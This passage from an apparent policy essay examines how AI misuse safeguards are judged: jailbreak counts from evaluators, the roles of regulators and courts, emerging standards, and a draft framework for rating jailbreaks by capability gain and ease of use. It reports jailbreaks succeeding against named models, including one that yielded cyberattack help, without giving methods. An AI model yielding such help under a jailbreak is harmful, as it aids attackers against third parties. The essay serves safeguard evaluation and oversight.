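These results bear on both claims in a safety case. They show that two models had weak safeguards and that stronger ones were practicable, since two other companies already had them. The makers of the weaker models could still argue that matching their rivals would cause too many false refusals, which a count of jailbreaks does not measure. Finding no jailbreaks also doesn't prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI found none on two models, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol.

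Evaluators may also depend on the companies they test. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker of model risks in December and also runs private evaluations for AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. These protections are sensible, but Gray Swan points out that much of the developers' own test data remains private. Without that data, an evaluator can find a weak safeguard but can't tell whether the company had already considered a better one.

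#### Government bodies in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is closer to a well-funded evaluator than to a regulator. It tests models, develops methods and researches safety cases, but it has relied on companies for access and has had no power to order a safeguard. It could give an expert opinion on a developer's register if the developer agreed to share the register.

The EU AI Office has more authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office could therefore ask for a company's register, if the company kept one. It would find it harder to require another safeguard once the company's risk was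 acceptable, because the EU's Code of Practice lets the company stop reducing the risk at that point.

The main American testing body is much weaker than its British counterpart. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money.

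In August, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer can't use a secret standard to decide whether to adopt a safeguard, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

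The US government has stopped a leading model faster than any other authority. Its export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market within days of launch because of a single reported jailbreak. That power is useful in an emergency but badly suited to judging hundreds of ordinary refusals, most of which need a small improvement, not a shutdown.

#### Courts

A court can compel a company to produce internal documents and has no commercial interest in the result. But it considers a safeguard only after somebody has suffered harm and brought a case. The victims of a ransom attack may never learn which model the gang used. Even if they do, they face the possibility that another company's model would have helped the gang just as much.

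The law also affects whether companies keep honest registers. In Britain, where the company bears the burden of proof, it can lose a case because a record is missing. In an American negligence claim, the injured person normally bears the burden, and a company's written refusal of a $200,000 safeguard would be strong evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to record the refusal. A regulator that wants honest registers would therefore have to make them compulsory, and could treat a missing entry more severely than a reasonable refusal that turned out to be wrong.

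In the best arrangement, the developer writes the safety case and the register, and an evaluator the developer did not choose tries to break the safeguards and challenges the estimates. When the developer's decision not to do more is a close call, a regulator decides whether it should stand. Courts deal with companies that hid something or ignored what they knew. No country has all of this for AI misuse.

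### Good practice that changes within months

A British nuclear inspector can usually start from settled standards, but an AI inspector would have very few. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, and most existing AI risk standards were written for systems with narrower uses. Car makers can derive specific requirements from the international safety standard ISO 26262, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds no equivalent for frontier models.

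A detailed standard could also become outdated almost as soon as a regulator endorsed it. If inspectors had required Anthropic's first misuse classifiers in early 2025, developers might still have been paying for them a year later, when a far cheaper system existed. For AI, it makes more sense to specify which attacks a safeguard must withstand and how many legitimate requests it may block, and to give every standard an expiry date.

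Several documents could contribute to such a standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five technical reports since April 2025 and shorter papers on subjects such as incident response. These are more useful as descriptions of current practice than as requirements. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is, by its own description, a snapshot of a fast-moving field. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) leaves the choice of baseline open and acknowledges that the public should help decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

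The UK institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are more methodical. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, a developer follows five steps: it defines the attacker and the harm it wants to prevent, describes its safeguards, tests them before release, tests them again after release, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. An inspector could require every developer to follow these steps, which are unlikely to become obsolete. But the steps are for gathering evidence, and a developer could follow them all and still not know whether it had to buy a better classifier.

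FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closest to filling that gap. It defines attacks that a model should withstand, based on publicly documented techniques that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet the standard without being secure. Such a low bar is plausible as a minimum, since a developer that failed to meet it would have to explain why it could not do what its competitors had done. A regulator would still need to check how the standard affects legitimate users before enforcing it.

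Companies know the most about safeguards, so they will probably write much of any standard. HSE accepts standards from trade associations, but only after judging them itself. Without that review, an industry body could settle on whatever all its members already do. For example, Google is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, and FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A standard that this model could pass would have required very little of Anthropic or OpenAI. A regulator can check whether a proposed standard would require any of the companies that wrote it to change something.

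### What should reopen a judgement?

A refusal is only as good as the facts behind it, and four kinds of event are likely to change those facts.

A safeguard failure is the most obvious reason to revisit the decision. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues keeps its testers working after release, has them monitor social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and corrects problems before the risk reaches the threshold. Under a continuing duty, it would also recheck the register of measures, because one that once duplicated a working safeguard may now be the best replacement for a broken one. A failure at another company can matter too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its member firms share jailbreaks and safety protocols with each other, so a member could not easily claim that it didn't know about a shared weakness.

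A more capable model changes the benefit side of every entry. Buhl and colleagues suggest writing a limit on improvement into the safety case. Their example includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for extra training that uses over 10% of the computing used in the original training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. This catches gradual improvements that a rule based on new model names would miss.

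A fall in the cost of a measure is easier to overlook, because nothing has gone wrong. In the invented entry, the decision reopens when the cost of checking every customer falls to $10 million. Somebody has to notice that fall, so the entry also has a fixed review date in case nobody does.

How strongly a successful attack suggests that the developer underestimated the risk depends on how many it expected. If it expects $25 million of harm a year and each attack causes $1 million in losses, it already expects about 25 successful attacks a year, so one more is not evidence that its estimate was wrong. Forty in a year would be hard to explain as bad luck if the attacks were independent. In the biological example, the developer expects one success in about 80 years, so a single attack in the first year would be a strong reason to reconsider its whole risk assessment.

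The developer should not be the only one to decide whether one of these events has occurred, because it could then avoid reopening a decision by calling a serious jailbreak minor. This is one reason to want a common scale.

### Rating jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft of such a scale. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that companies without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste effort on minor ones. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the two ends of each scale.

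| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do as well with other models or tools | The model is about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
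| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together, the four scores produce a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the system before then.

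Assessors measure a jailbreak's capability gain against what attackers can already use, so the baseline changes over time. Anthropic, which proposed a similar scale in July, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

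That is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and it might also have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the program that the jailbreak had produced, so the jailbreak would probably have scored zero for capability gain. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, so officials would have needed someone independent to repeat it.

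The moving baseline is much less suitable for deciding whether to reconsider a refused safeguard. If anyone can break a rival's model for $58, a jailbreak of an equally capable model with strong safeguards might also score zero. The score would fall because of the rival's carelessness, even if some attackers would never have switched to the rival's model. A regulator could avoid this by asking for a second rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and using it to decide when a developer must revisit its register.
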